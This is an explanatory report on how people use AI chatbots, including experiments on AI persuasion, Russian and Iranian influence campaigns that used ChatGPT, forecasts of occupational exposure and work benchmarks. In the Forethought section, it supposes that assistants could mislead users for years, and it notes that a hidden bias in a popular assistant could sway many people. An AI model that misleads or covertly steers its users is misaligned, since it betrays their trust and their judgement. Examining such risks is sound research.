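The best baseline is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its individual accounts and the source of the 4% figure for programming. The study uses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A language model labelled each message by topic, purpose and whether it was for paid work, so no researcher read anyone's conversation. The sample leaves out company accounts, people under 18, people who had refused to let OpenAI train models on their messages, and deleted conversations, so it probably undercounts schoolwork and embarrassing questions. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI.

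In July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or three to four a day each. Over the year to June 2025, work messages grew a little more than threefold and all others eightfold. The share unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%, mainly because people who already used ChatGPT changed what they asked it.

Nearly 80% of conversations fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two with a runner. The qualifying time for the Boston Marathon is information, since it is the same for everybody of a given age and sex, while a training plan that suits the runner's fitness is guidance. About 10% of all messages asked for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, but that was still about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June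 2025. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first, but it relied on posts and articles people had written about their AI use, which are probably a poor sample of what most people do.

The researchers also divided messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, such as which of two phone contracts is cheaper. "Doing" means having the system produce something, such as a letter cancelling a contract. "Expressing" means sharing a feeling or opinion without asking for anything. Asking made up 49% of messages, doing 40% and expressing 11%. Doing was the most common category only in work-related messages, where it made up 56%.

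Since then the number of people using ChatGPT has passed 1 billion, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses in August 2026, though images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing tasks at work as outside it, where asking is still the largest category. This is the main figure behind the paper's title, but it compares two settings, so it doesn't by itself show the move from questions to tasks that the title suggests. The 2025 figures imply a ratio somewhat below two, so the difference between use at work and outside it has probably grown.

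Individual users also seem to rely on the system more as time passes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, they send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence, because a running total can only go up. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September, still excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. The 73% is therefore a share of use on individual accounts, and the share for all of OpenAI's products would be lower.

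Claude's users are more focused on work than ChatGPT's, but they also ask it personal questions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that personal use made up about 35% of conversations in its chat and office products on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. These shares aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 73% because Anthropic counts coursework separately. The personal share could also rise at weekends without people asking more personal questions. If the number of personal conversations stayed level and all others fell by 45%, the share would go from 35% to about 49%.

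The topics change from slide decks and business letters to medical questions, emotional support and investment advice. Guidance was the third most common output of Claude conversations, at 11%, after explanations and documents. More than 80% of that guidance was personal. Tax requests reached eight times their average May level on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline.

### Forethought's case for "epistemics first"

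The research group Forethought makes the most developed argument that large numbers of users will lead to a large effect, though the numbers alone don't amount to one. Its December 2025 essay sketches three paths that AI might take.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. People then have to deal with superintelligent systems using roughly today's institutions. On the "turbocharged economy" path, agents take on increasingly large tasks in many industries. Research speeds up, many workers lose their jobs, governments struggle to keep pace, and the intelligence explosion comes later. On the "epistemics first" path (epistemic means concerning knowledge), AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works mostly in the background, more like a search engine or social media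 feed than a worker, and the stronger agents that arrive later plug into the same systems.

The right preparations depend on which uses come first. If advice comes first, the people who have to handle much stronger AI will have better forecasts and better ways to reach agreements than anyone has now. But they could also find that their assistants have been misleading them for years. Forethought therefore wants people to work out early how to measure which tools deserve trust. It also holds that funders and developers can change the order, for instance by speeding up tools that help people coordinate.

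Forethought lists several factors for judging the order in which changes will come, including what each requires technically, who is investing in it and how long people would take to adopt it. Everyday advice requires relatively little technically, because a chatbot only has to produce text for a person to read and act on. More ambitious versions, such as foresight as routine as a weather forecast, need systems with a proven record of being right.

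Investment is harder to judge. Nobody needs to fund a separate adviser, because a model built to write code and contracts can also explain a tax form. But few customers pay specifically for better judgement, while advertisers, campaigners and governments have an obvious reason to pay for influence over other people's judgement. Investment may therefore go first to AI that influences people's judgement rather than AI that improves it.

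Adoption has been quick, with a billion users in under four years. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter edition of the essay, adds that some tools can matter without many direct users. Journalists could consult an automated forecaster and pass on what they learn, much as weather forecasts do with satellite data. Forethought also quotes a 1991 argument for hypertext, text with links between documents, whose author thought it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do. The web reached that many readers within a few years.

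All this is good evidence of early and widespread use, but weaker evidence of a transformation, because a chatbot often replaces something that worked nearly as well. Chatterji and colleagues describe seeking information on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. Someone who would get the same marathon time from either saves a minute by using ChatGPT but ends up with the same belief. Advice changes a belief or decision only if the person would otherwise have thought or done something else, and finding that out takes an experiment with a comparison group.

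### Experiments on changing minds

Most of the strong experiments concern politics, with researchers instructing a model to argue for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with a model and rated them again. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41%) more than a fixed message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply a total effect of about 10 points per conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or roughly 4 points.

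*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals, then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For a follow-up study, 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them.

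| Persuader | Shift compared with the control group (points) | Lead of the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 | 4.2 |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 points, enough to take someone who starts at 40 on the scale from mild opposition to mild support. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. None of the 275 persuaders tested did better than the AI's average.

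The last row of the table suggests why. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It won mostly by supplying more material, so the result may not carry over to speech, where listeners can take in only a limited number of words per minute.

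Some experiments test whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people for real donations to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on both political behaviour and attitudes, in large experiments on a range of topics.

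Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 show that conversations with AI can change beliefs and some decisions, but they are much less informative about ordinary advice. In the political experiments, researchers told the model which side to take and recruited people to talk to it, usually comparing it with a neutral chat or a human rival. A user who asks about a rash has no opponent and would otherwise have searched the web or called a doctor. To test everyday advice, researchers could randomly assign people with the same medical question to a chatbot or a search engine, then record what each person believed and did a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that everyday conversations with chatbots can shift people's political views. This makes an unintended effect plausible, but its size can't be inferred from the 13-point figure.

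### Covert campaigns by Russia and Iran

Even if AI can out-argue champion debaters, propagandists in the best-documented recent cases mostly used it for work other than long private conversations with voters. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign aimed at Latin America and an Iranian campaign, both of which relied on ChatGPT accounts that the company then banned.

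The Russian operators used an invented identity to run a fake research institute, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the institute posed as a platform for studying relations between India and Latin America. It recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was the recruits' own research. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

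By the operators' own account, the campaign's most successful trick was to pose as a regional education authority in Peru. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they got some schools to organise activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A false letter or phone call could have fooled the schools without AI. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one of the events. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

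The Iranian campaign benefited more from the technology. Its operators invented seven American or Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitch emails to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, including at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor, a British site. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that real outlets would accept. Getting into one of the outlets, the American site Daily Kos, was easier because anybody can post in its community section without review.

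The same operators also had ChatGPT write social media comments in English and Persian about the war between the United States and Iran. The comments drew only single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many from the campaign's own accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

OpenAI rated the impact of each effort on a six-step scale. It gave the Russian campaign a 5, its first for an operation it had disrupted, and the Iranian articles a 4. The comments received a 2, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The scale reflects how far a message spreads rather than how many people it convinces. No one has measured whether readers of the planted articles changed their minds. The operators' own claims are unreliable, since the Russians asked ChatGPT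 to find events they could take credit for and the Iranians used a misleading formula to inflate their results.

The efforts that spread furthest relied on the audience or authority of a school, an editor or a politician. AI has made propaganda easier to write, but writing was never the hard part. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had agreed to talk with a stranger, whereas a propagandist has to find people who will. A company whose chatbot people already consult every day doesn't have this problem. A bias in a popular assistant could therefore reach far more people than any fake institute, and OpenAI's reports would not reveal such a bias because they cover other people's misuse of its product.

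### Convenience and automation

This use doesn't obviously replace any jobs, so one can object that it is a convenience, like a better search engine, and doesn't belong in a list with programming and drug discovery. The objection has some force, because people already looked up recipes before 2022, and saving them two minutes of searching doesn't ordinarily count as automation.

Much of the work people do is unpaid, such as planning meals, helping a child with fractions and filling in a tax return. Economists call this home production. Chatterji and colleagues think AI's effect outside paid work is similar in size to its effect on paid work, and possibly larger. They cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to American consumers in 2024 than they paid for it. The estimate comes from choice experiments, which ask people to choose between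 a product and sums of money. Businesses spent a small fraction of that amount on AI coding tools in 2025, though the tools were presumably worth more to the businesses than they cost.

Some advice also replaces paid work without causing job losses that would show up in statistics. A person who asks Claude about a tax deduction might otherwise have paid an accountant, asked a cousin or guessed, and usage records don't show which. Users ask for teaching in 10% of ChatGPT messages, so private tutors may have reason to worry, but they could lose hours one family at a time for years before the loss appeared in employment figures.

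Advice and automation are even harder to tell apart at work. Chatterji and colleagues found that getting information and making decisions were among the five most common uses of ChatGPT in nearly every occupation, and that educated people in well-paid professions were more likely to ask it for information or advice. They think much of ChatGPT's value comes from advising people who still do the work themselves. Anthropic's observed exposure measure gives this kind of advice less weight than automated work and omits private questions, so a ranking of first uses based on it would place everyday advice far lower than one based on the number of users.

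If "first" refers to regular use, everyday advice has the strongest claim of any use, at least by number of people. It also became possible early, because a chatbot can be useful while making mistakes. It gives one answer and a person decides what to do with it, whereas an agent has to get many steps right in a row. But the person who asks is often the one least able to spot an error. Some answers are easy to look up, such as a race's qualifying time, but a patient usually can't check a diagnosis.

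Advice does not come first when uses are measured by money, because explanations cost little to produce, people can get them free, and the $97 billion of value does not appear in any company's accounts.

The claim is unproven in the sense that matters to Forethought, which is social change. Forethought expects an intermediate stage in which AI, like social media, changes how people deal with each other on a large scale without much altering who holds power. It expects something comparable to literacy or liberal democracy only after that. The usage figures fit the beginning of the intermediate stage, but they would look much the same if chatbots had only replaced search engines. Telling these apart would require comparing the medical, financial and political choices of people who rely on chatbots with those of similar people who don't, and the second group is shrinking every month.

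## How well forecasts and measurements have predicted the order

Researchers were predicting which work AI would take over long before general AI systems existed, and by late 2026 people had used these systems enough to check the predictions. Most forecasters had asked which jobs a machine could do or when it would pass some test, and hardly any had asked which use would come first, so readers have to infer the order from their answers.

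### Rating jobs from their descriptions

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, probably the most quoted forecast of its decade. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 American occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not. They then described 702 occupations by nine O\*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The ratings represented awkward handwork, creativity and dealing with people, which they expected to be hard for computers. A statistical model trained on the 70 labelled occupations used the ratings to estimate every occupation's probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% made up 47% of American employment, and Frey and Osborne thought computers might be able to do them within a decade or two.

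Ten years later Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated how much language models could speed up individual tasks. A task scored 1 if a model alone could halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Booking a restaurant table scored 0.5 because the model would have to use a booking service. A job's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. People who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI did much of the rating, and GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the human raters were not a varied group and did not know many of the jobs well. They made no prediction about dates.

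The two forecasts differ sharply on intellectual work. Frey and Osborne gave mathematicians about a 5% chance of automation. Ten years later, the human raters marked all of a mathematician's tasks as exposed, at least with extra software, and GPT-4 judged that a model could speed them all up even without extra software. The proofs of 2026 fit the later forecast better. The 2023 scores also did well for the least exposed jobs. Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. In 2026, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics were among the jobs for which Anthropic saw too little use of Claude to count.

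The best check for the jobs in between is a national survey by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), reported in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, they showed American workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which they did, and for which of those they regularly used generative AI. They also fitted a line across all the occupations to convert the 2023 scores into expected rates of use. The table compares both old forecasts with what workers reported. It uses some of the largest errors in the 2023 scores, so it is not a typical sample.

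| Occupation | Chance of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Expected use (from the 2023 scores) | Reported use at work, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 1.5% | 55% | 87% |
| Chief executives | 1.5% | 52% | 80% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 61% | 30% |
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 56% | 27% |
| Bank tellers | 98% | 52% | 18% |
| Receptionists | 96% | 54% | 8% |

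Frey and Osborne's column ranks the occupations in almost exactly the reverse of the survey's order. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they were estimating whether a computer could replace the worker, and a scientist who uses AI all day has not been replaced. The survey also reaches only people who still have the job. If a company puts a voice bot on its phone line, no receptionist will report using it. Clerical work may therefore be moving to AI faster than the last column suggests, and the usage logs described below give some support for this. Frey and Osborne's clearer mistake was to treat originality as a barrier to automation.

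The 2023 scores did better, but all six occupations scored between 52% and 61%, so the scores barely distinguish them. Across all occupations, the version that assumes extra software explains about 50% of the differences in use, while the version that counts only what a model can do alone explains less than 5%. Forecasts therefore work better when they assume that somebody will build the software. A 2021 score by Felten and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT and compares the abilities a job needs with what AI can do, explains 53%. A 2018 score for machine learning in general explains almost none of the differences.

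Bick and colleagues think the clerks use AI less than expected because of confidential data, rigid procedures, limited technical skills and little incentive to try. Workers in jobs with more use than expected are often free to decide how they work. Some of those jobs look odd, though. Construction equipment operators reported 61% use against an expected 20%, and laundry workers 49% against 21%. The comparison included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. In a sample that small, a true rate of 40% will come out at 60% or more about one time in 18, and such errors tend to show up among the largest gaps between expected and reported use.

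Exposure rankings also depend on how tasks are combined into a score for each job. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), 44% of massage therapists' tasks count as exposed, but those tasks, mostly record-keeping and treatment plans, take up an estimated 16% of their working time. Weighting tasks by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and shifted the top of the ranking away from clerical work towards analysis.

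Rankings of occupations made for the United States also apply less well to poorer countries. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model rate nearly 19,000 tasks separately for 124 countries, taking local conditions into account. The typical rich country's ranking correlates at 0.95 with the American one, where 1 would mean the same order. In low-income countries the figure is 0.76. Even a capable model can't work with a shop's records, for example, if the shop doesn't keep them digitally.

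Even an accurate exposure score may be a poor guide to what happens to a job. Anthropic's economists cite an earlier measure that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

### Asking the experts

Surveys of AI researchers, unlike exposure scores, include predicted dates. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI. For the first survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), 352 researchers estimated in 2016 when AI would reach particular milestones. The table gives the year by which the median answer put the chance of reaching each milestone at 50%.

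| Milestone | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | Demonstrations, but no robot known to match the worker on ordinary laundry |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021, with OpenAI's original Codex model |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | About 2023 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | 2026 | 2022 or 2023, with ChatGPT |
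| Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless freight on a Texas route from 2025, but people still drive nearly all trucks |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | December 2025, when a system from the company Axiom solved all 12 problems, some after the time limit |
| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026 |

The researchers' forecasts for reading, writing and simple code were within about three years on every milestone, and usually too late. They did badly at ordering computer tasks relative to physical ones. They expected a robot to fold shirts 28 years before a program could match the best mathematics students, but the program came first.

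A larger survey of 2,778 respondents in late 2023 gave earlier dates for most milestones, but respondents still expected AI to take two decades or more to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes, one of the Millennium Prize problems, less than three years later.

The answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to defend. The order of the answers to a single question is therefore more useful than the dates, though it was badly wrong about mathematics.

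Forecasts by people who use AI at work contain even less information about the order. In the survey that Anthropic began in April 2026, nearly 60% of respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks within a year. A software engineer and a construction manager expected about the same increase. If everyone expects the same increase, the forecasts only reproduce today's order.

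### Matching conversations to tasks

Usage logs record what people already do, so they don't rely on prediction, but the conversations aren't labeled with the user's job. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the usual method with public data so that outsiders can follow each step. They kept about 1.67 million distinct English chats from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and a language model classified 47% of them as related to work.

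Suppose one of the remaining users typed, "Tell the Hendersons their invoice is three weeks late, but nicely." A model first summarizes this as a request for a polite payment reminder. A second model turns that summary, and the description of every O\*NET task, into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program picks the three closest tasks, and another model removes any that don't match. If two of the remaining tasks belong to bookkeepers and one to secretaries, the program assigns two-thirds of the chat to bookkeepers and one-third to secretaries. About 85% of the work chats had at least one task left after the poor matches were removed.

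Anthropic's method differs in the middle step, where it sorts the O\*NET tasks into a tree and a model works down from broad headings to a single task. In Anthropic (2026), Claude also answers a fixed set of questions about each anonymised transcript, such as whether the user wanted help with work, study or private life.

Observed exposure builds on these matches. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as something a language model can speed up and Claude's users do it for work often enough to pass a threshold. Automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. A job's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

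The medical assistant in this example is imaginary and the shares of time are invented, but Eloundou and colleagues did give authorising drug refills the highest score, and Anthropic had not seen anybody use Claude for it.

| Task | Share of time | Can a model speed it up? | Use seen in the logs | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying details from patients' forms | 25% | Yes | Automated | 25 points |
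| Writing letters to patients | 15% | Yes | Augmented | 7.5 points |
| Authorising drug refills | 20% | Yes | None | 0 |
| Taking blood and preparing rooms | 40% | No | None | 0 |

This assistant's theoretical exposure is 60% and their observed exposure is 32.5%. If the clinic lets its software write the letters unaided next year, observed exposure rises to 40% even if no model improves.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), published by Anthropic in March 2026, reported that computer and mathematical jobs had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any single occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of workers were in jobs with no observed exposure. The usage data were from August and November 2025. The theoretical ratings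 reflect the language models of early 2023, so the 94% is not a ceiling on what the models of 2026 can do.

The gap between 33% and 94% probably includes some of the tasks AI will be used for next. But it mixes tasks that people haven't yet started using AI for with tasks that a law, a privacy rule or a missing software connection keeps out of reach, and the measure doesn't separate them. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) similarly argues that observed use can badly understate what AI could do in industries that adopt slowly.

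The 2023 ratings agree with the usage logs. Tasks that scored 1 make up about 15% of all O\*NET tasks but account for 68% of the Claude use that Anthropic observed. Tasks that scored 0 make up about half of all tasks but account for 3% of that use. Across 756 groups of occupations, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 scores and observed exposure. This correlation is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic uses the scores to decide which tasks can count toward observed exposure.

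### Whose conversations, and which tasks

Programmers are heavily over-represented among Claude's users, as the figures for software work showed. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that the skew is greater in business channels, where computer and mathematical tasks make up 52% of conversations, against 32% among consumers. At the other extreme, food preparation workers hold 8.8% of American jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations.

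Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's measure from ten sets of conversations, keeping everything else the same, and used each version to estimate how AI had affected employment. The estimates varied by a factor of 1.9. Switching from Claude's consumer users to its business users changed whether the estimate showed job losses or gains. Using such a measure to choose whom to retrain would be risky. In their example of a $10 billion retraining fund, 39% of the money would go to occupations that don't look exposed once one adjusts the figures to match the workforce.

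Anthropic checked its measure against the American government's job projections. For every 10 points of extra observed exposure, projected growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower, while the 2023 scores alone showed no such link. Yin and Ogut's adjustment removes 45% of the link. The check was not very strong, since it compares one forecast with another, and Anthropic notes that past government projections did little better than extending the existing trend.

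Matching conversations to tasks introduces a different error. O\*NET describes tasks by their purpose in a particular job, but the model classifying a chat usually has no information about the user's job. An economics professor who asks for help with a dataset is doing research, but the model is likely to classify the chat as analysing data, which O\*NET lists for other occupations. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages were matched to editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. The ten largest tasks account for between 46% and 61% of conversations in the logs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, compared with 22% in the workers' own reports.

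The three companies' logs and the worker survey agree only weakly about which tasks people use AI for, with a correlation below 0.4 between any two of the four sources. Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the platforms' users rather than from errors, because programmers prefer Claude and office workers get Microsoft's assistant with their software. Still, a task's share in one company's logs is a poor estimate of how many workers use AI for it.

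Anthropic's ranking and Bick and colleagues' survey disagree about customer service representatives. They are second in the ranking, yet only 30% of them told Bick and colleagues that they used AI. Anthropic says it increasingly sees their main tasks in requests that arrive from other companies' software. Both findings would make sense if companies automate the chats while the remaining staff work much as before. In that case, usage logs would be better at detecting automation and worker surveys better at detecting augmentation, but nobody has tested this directly.

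For the next few months, the most reliable forecast may be that people will keep using AI as they do now. Bick and colleagues' ranking of occupations by use in November 2025 had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking for May 2026. The best exposure score had a correlation of 0.73 with all four rounds pooled. The comparison isn't exact, but pooling removes some of the noise, which if anything favours the score. However, a forecast that current use will continue can't predict a new use.

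### Tests on paid work

A test can show that a use has become possible before anyone adopts it. METR's time horizon does this mostly for software, while two other tests cover a wider range of paid work.

OpenAI published GDPval in autumn 2025. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with long experience in each occupation supplied tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet, along with the finished product. A model gets the same instructions and files the professional had. Another professional in the same occupation compares the two results without knowing who made which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

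The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Because ties count in its favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score slightly above 50%. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Much stronger models have come out since and have little room left to improve on this measure.

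The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gave a very different picture. It consists of 240 real freelance projects, including 3D models, animated videos, architectural drawings, games and data dashboards. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took under 12. An agent succeeds on a project only if human judges decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%.

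In tests a few weeks apart in 2025, AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed almost all of the freelance projects. Somerstep and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to each team making up its own set of tasks. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, mostly end in a document, and come with instructions that contain everything needed. The freelance projects are longer, and the client often wants something to look at, listen to or play. Together, the two results were a fairly good forecast that reports and spreadsheets would come first and large multimedia projects later.

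Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to as high as 41.3% within 13 months, so the low early score was a poor guide to how soon AI could do freelancers' work. Anthropic reported the 41.3%, nearly 100 of the projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 each scored about 21%.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the failures of the 2025 agents by type, and some results failed in several ways. Nearly half of the results were not good enough, with crude drawings or robotic voices. More than a third were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Almost a fifth had broken or empty files, and in about a seventh the parts did not match, as when a house looked different between views. The 59% that the best agent still fails probably contains fewer broken files, since an agent can easily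 check whether a file opens. Poor quality is likely to last longer because an agent has no quick test for whether an animation looks amateurish.

Neither test shows which work people will delegate to AI. In GDPval's first results, the best model did better on the work of counter and rental clerks than on that of software developers, but in 2026 developers used AI far more than clerks did. Somerstep and colleagues ran a third kind of test, which gave an agent invented office requests in nine occupations. They also found that ability exceeded actual use, though the agent got only about 60% of the individual software commands right. Their test is easy to repeat but fairly artificial, because the same model did the work and simulated the software and the user.

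### Early adopters and spending

Early adopters often find a use before the companies selling the product do. They also seem to carry AI use from one task to the next. Bick and colleagues could explain 11% of the differences in who uses AI for a task by knowing the task, and 44% when they also allowed for some people using AI more than others. Workers who had already been using it six months earlier applied it to 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, out of an average of 4.7. This may be because keen people start sooner, so Bick and colleagues also looked at workers whose other tasks happened to be ones where AI is popular. A 10-point rise in AI use on those other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the task in question.

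If that is right, a good guess for the next use is whatever else current users do at work. Programmers also write reports and plan projects, so one could have expected agents to spread to those tasks early. The guess fails when early users are unlike everyone else, and Anthropic's own offices are an extreme case. Only 12% of the people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude were women. Those women used Claude Code in a smaller share of their sessions than men in the same kind of job, and delegated fewer whole tasks. Early adopters also tend to choose tasks where mistakes do little harm, so their success may not carry over to a hospital.

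Spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm, and in 2025 it correctly pointed to coding. But it lags behind use, since a firm usually pays for a tool after its staff have tried it. It also leaves out free use, so it barely reflected that everyday advice had become the most common use. Sellers distort it too, by giving away access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or by paying for proofs that no customer would buy.

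The last column of this table is a judgement about the order each kind of evidence implied, not about its predicted dates or job losses.

| Evidence | How far ahead | Main bias | Record on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Several years, without dates | Raters judge a task's description, not the workplace | The 2023 scores were good on mathematics, programming and manual jobs, and too high for clerks who use AI themselves. Frey and Osborne's were nearly backwards for use |
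| Expert surveys | Decades | Answers shift with the wording | Good on writing and simple code, far too late on mathematics, too early on handwork |
| Usage logs and observed exposure | Months | One company's customers, and vague matching of chats to tasks | Early and correct on programming, unreliable on the exact share of each task |
| Surveys of workers | About six months | No view of work that has left the worker's desk | The steadiest guide to the near future, but no help with new uses |
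| GDPval | About a year | Short tasks with complete instructions | Right that documents would come early, poor at ranking occupations by use |
| Remote Labor Index | A year or more | Mostly design, media and other freelance work | Right that large projects would come later, but easy to misread as much later |
| Early adopters | Perhaps a year | Technical, mostly male, and free to experiment | Right on coding, untested for most other work |
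| Spending | Little or none | Leaves out free use and includes subsidies | Right on coding, almost silent on everyday advice and mathematics |

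## Why some tasks are automated before others

Usage logs and exposure scores show which tasks AI took over early, but not why. Most economic explanations start with the cost of automating a task, then add another factor, such as a shortage of compute or dependencies between tasks.

### When a task is worth handing over

A firm saves money by giving a task to an AI system if

c + v × w + p × E < h × w

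Here c is the cost of running the system on the task, v is the number of hours somebody spends checking the result, and w is that person's hourly wage. p is the chance that a mistake gets past the check, and E is what that mistake costs. On the right, h is the number of hours a person would need to do the task without help.

The table applies this to two invented tasks. In one, a software company wants someone to search part of its code for a security flaw. In the other, a bank has to send $5 million to a supplier's account.

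| | Bug search | Bank payment |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $150 | $0.10 |
| Checking time × wage | 30 minutes at $100 an hour = $50 | 3 minutes at $40 an hour = $2 |
| Chance of error × cost of error | 10% × $1,000 = $100 | 0.01% × $2,000,000 = $200 |
| Total with AI | $300 | $202.10 |
| Cost if a person does it | 40 hours = $4,000 | 30 minutes = $20 |

The bug search would be worth handing over to an agent even if it cost 25 times as much to run. The agent supplies a test case, so an engineer needs only half an hour to confirm a flaw, and a false report that slips through wastes about ten hours of somebody's time.

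Automating the payment is not worthwhile because of the expected loss from errors. The system sends only one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, but each of those costs the bank $2 million on average after it has recovered what it can. A cheaper model would not help, because the system is already almost free. To save money, the bank needs an error rate below about 1 in 112,000. To be 95% sure from testing alone that a system is this reliable, it would have to see about 335,000 payments go through without a mistake. The bank could check each payment more carefully, but having a clerk repeat the whole half-hour of work would use up the entire saving.

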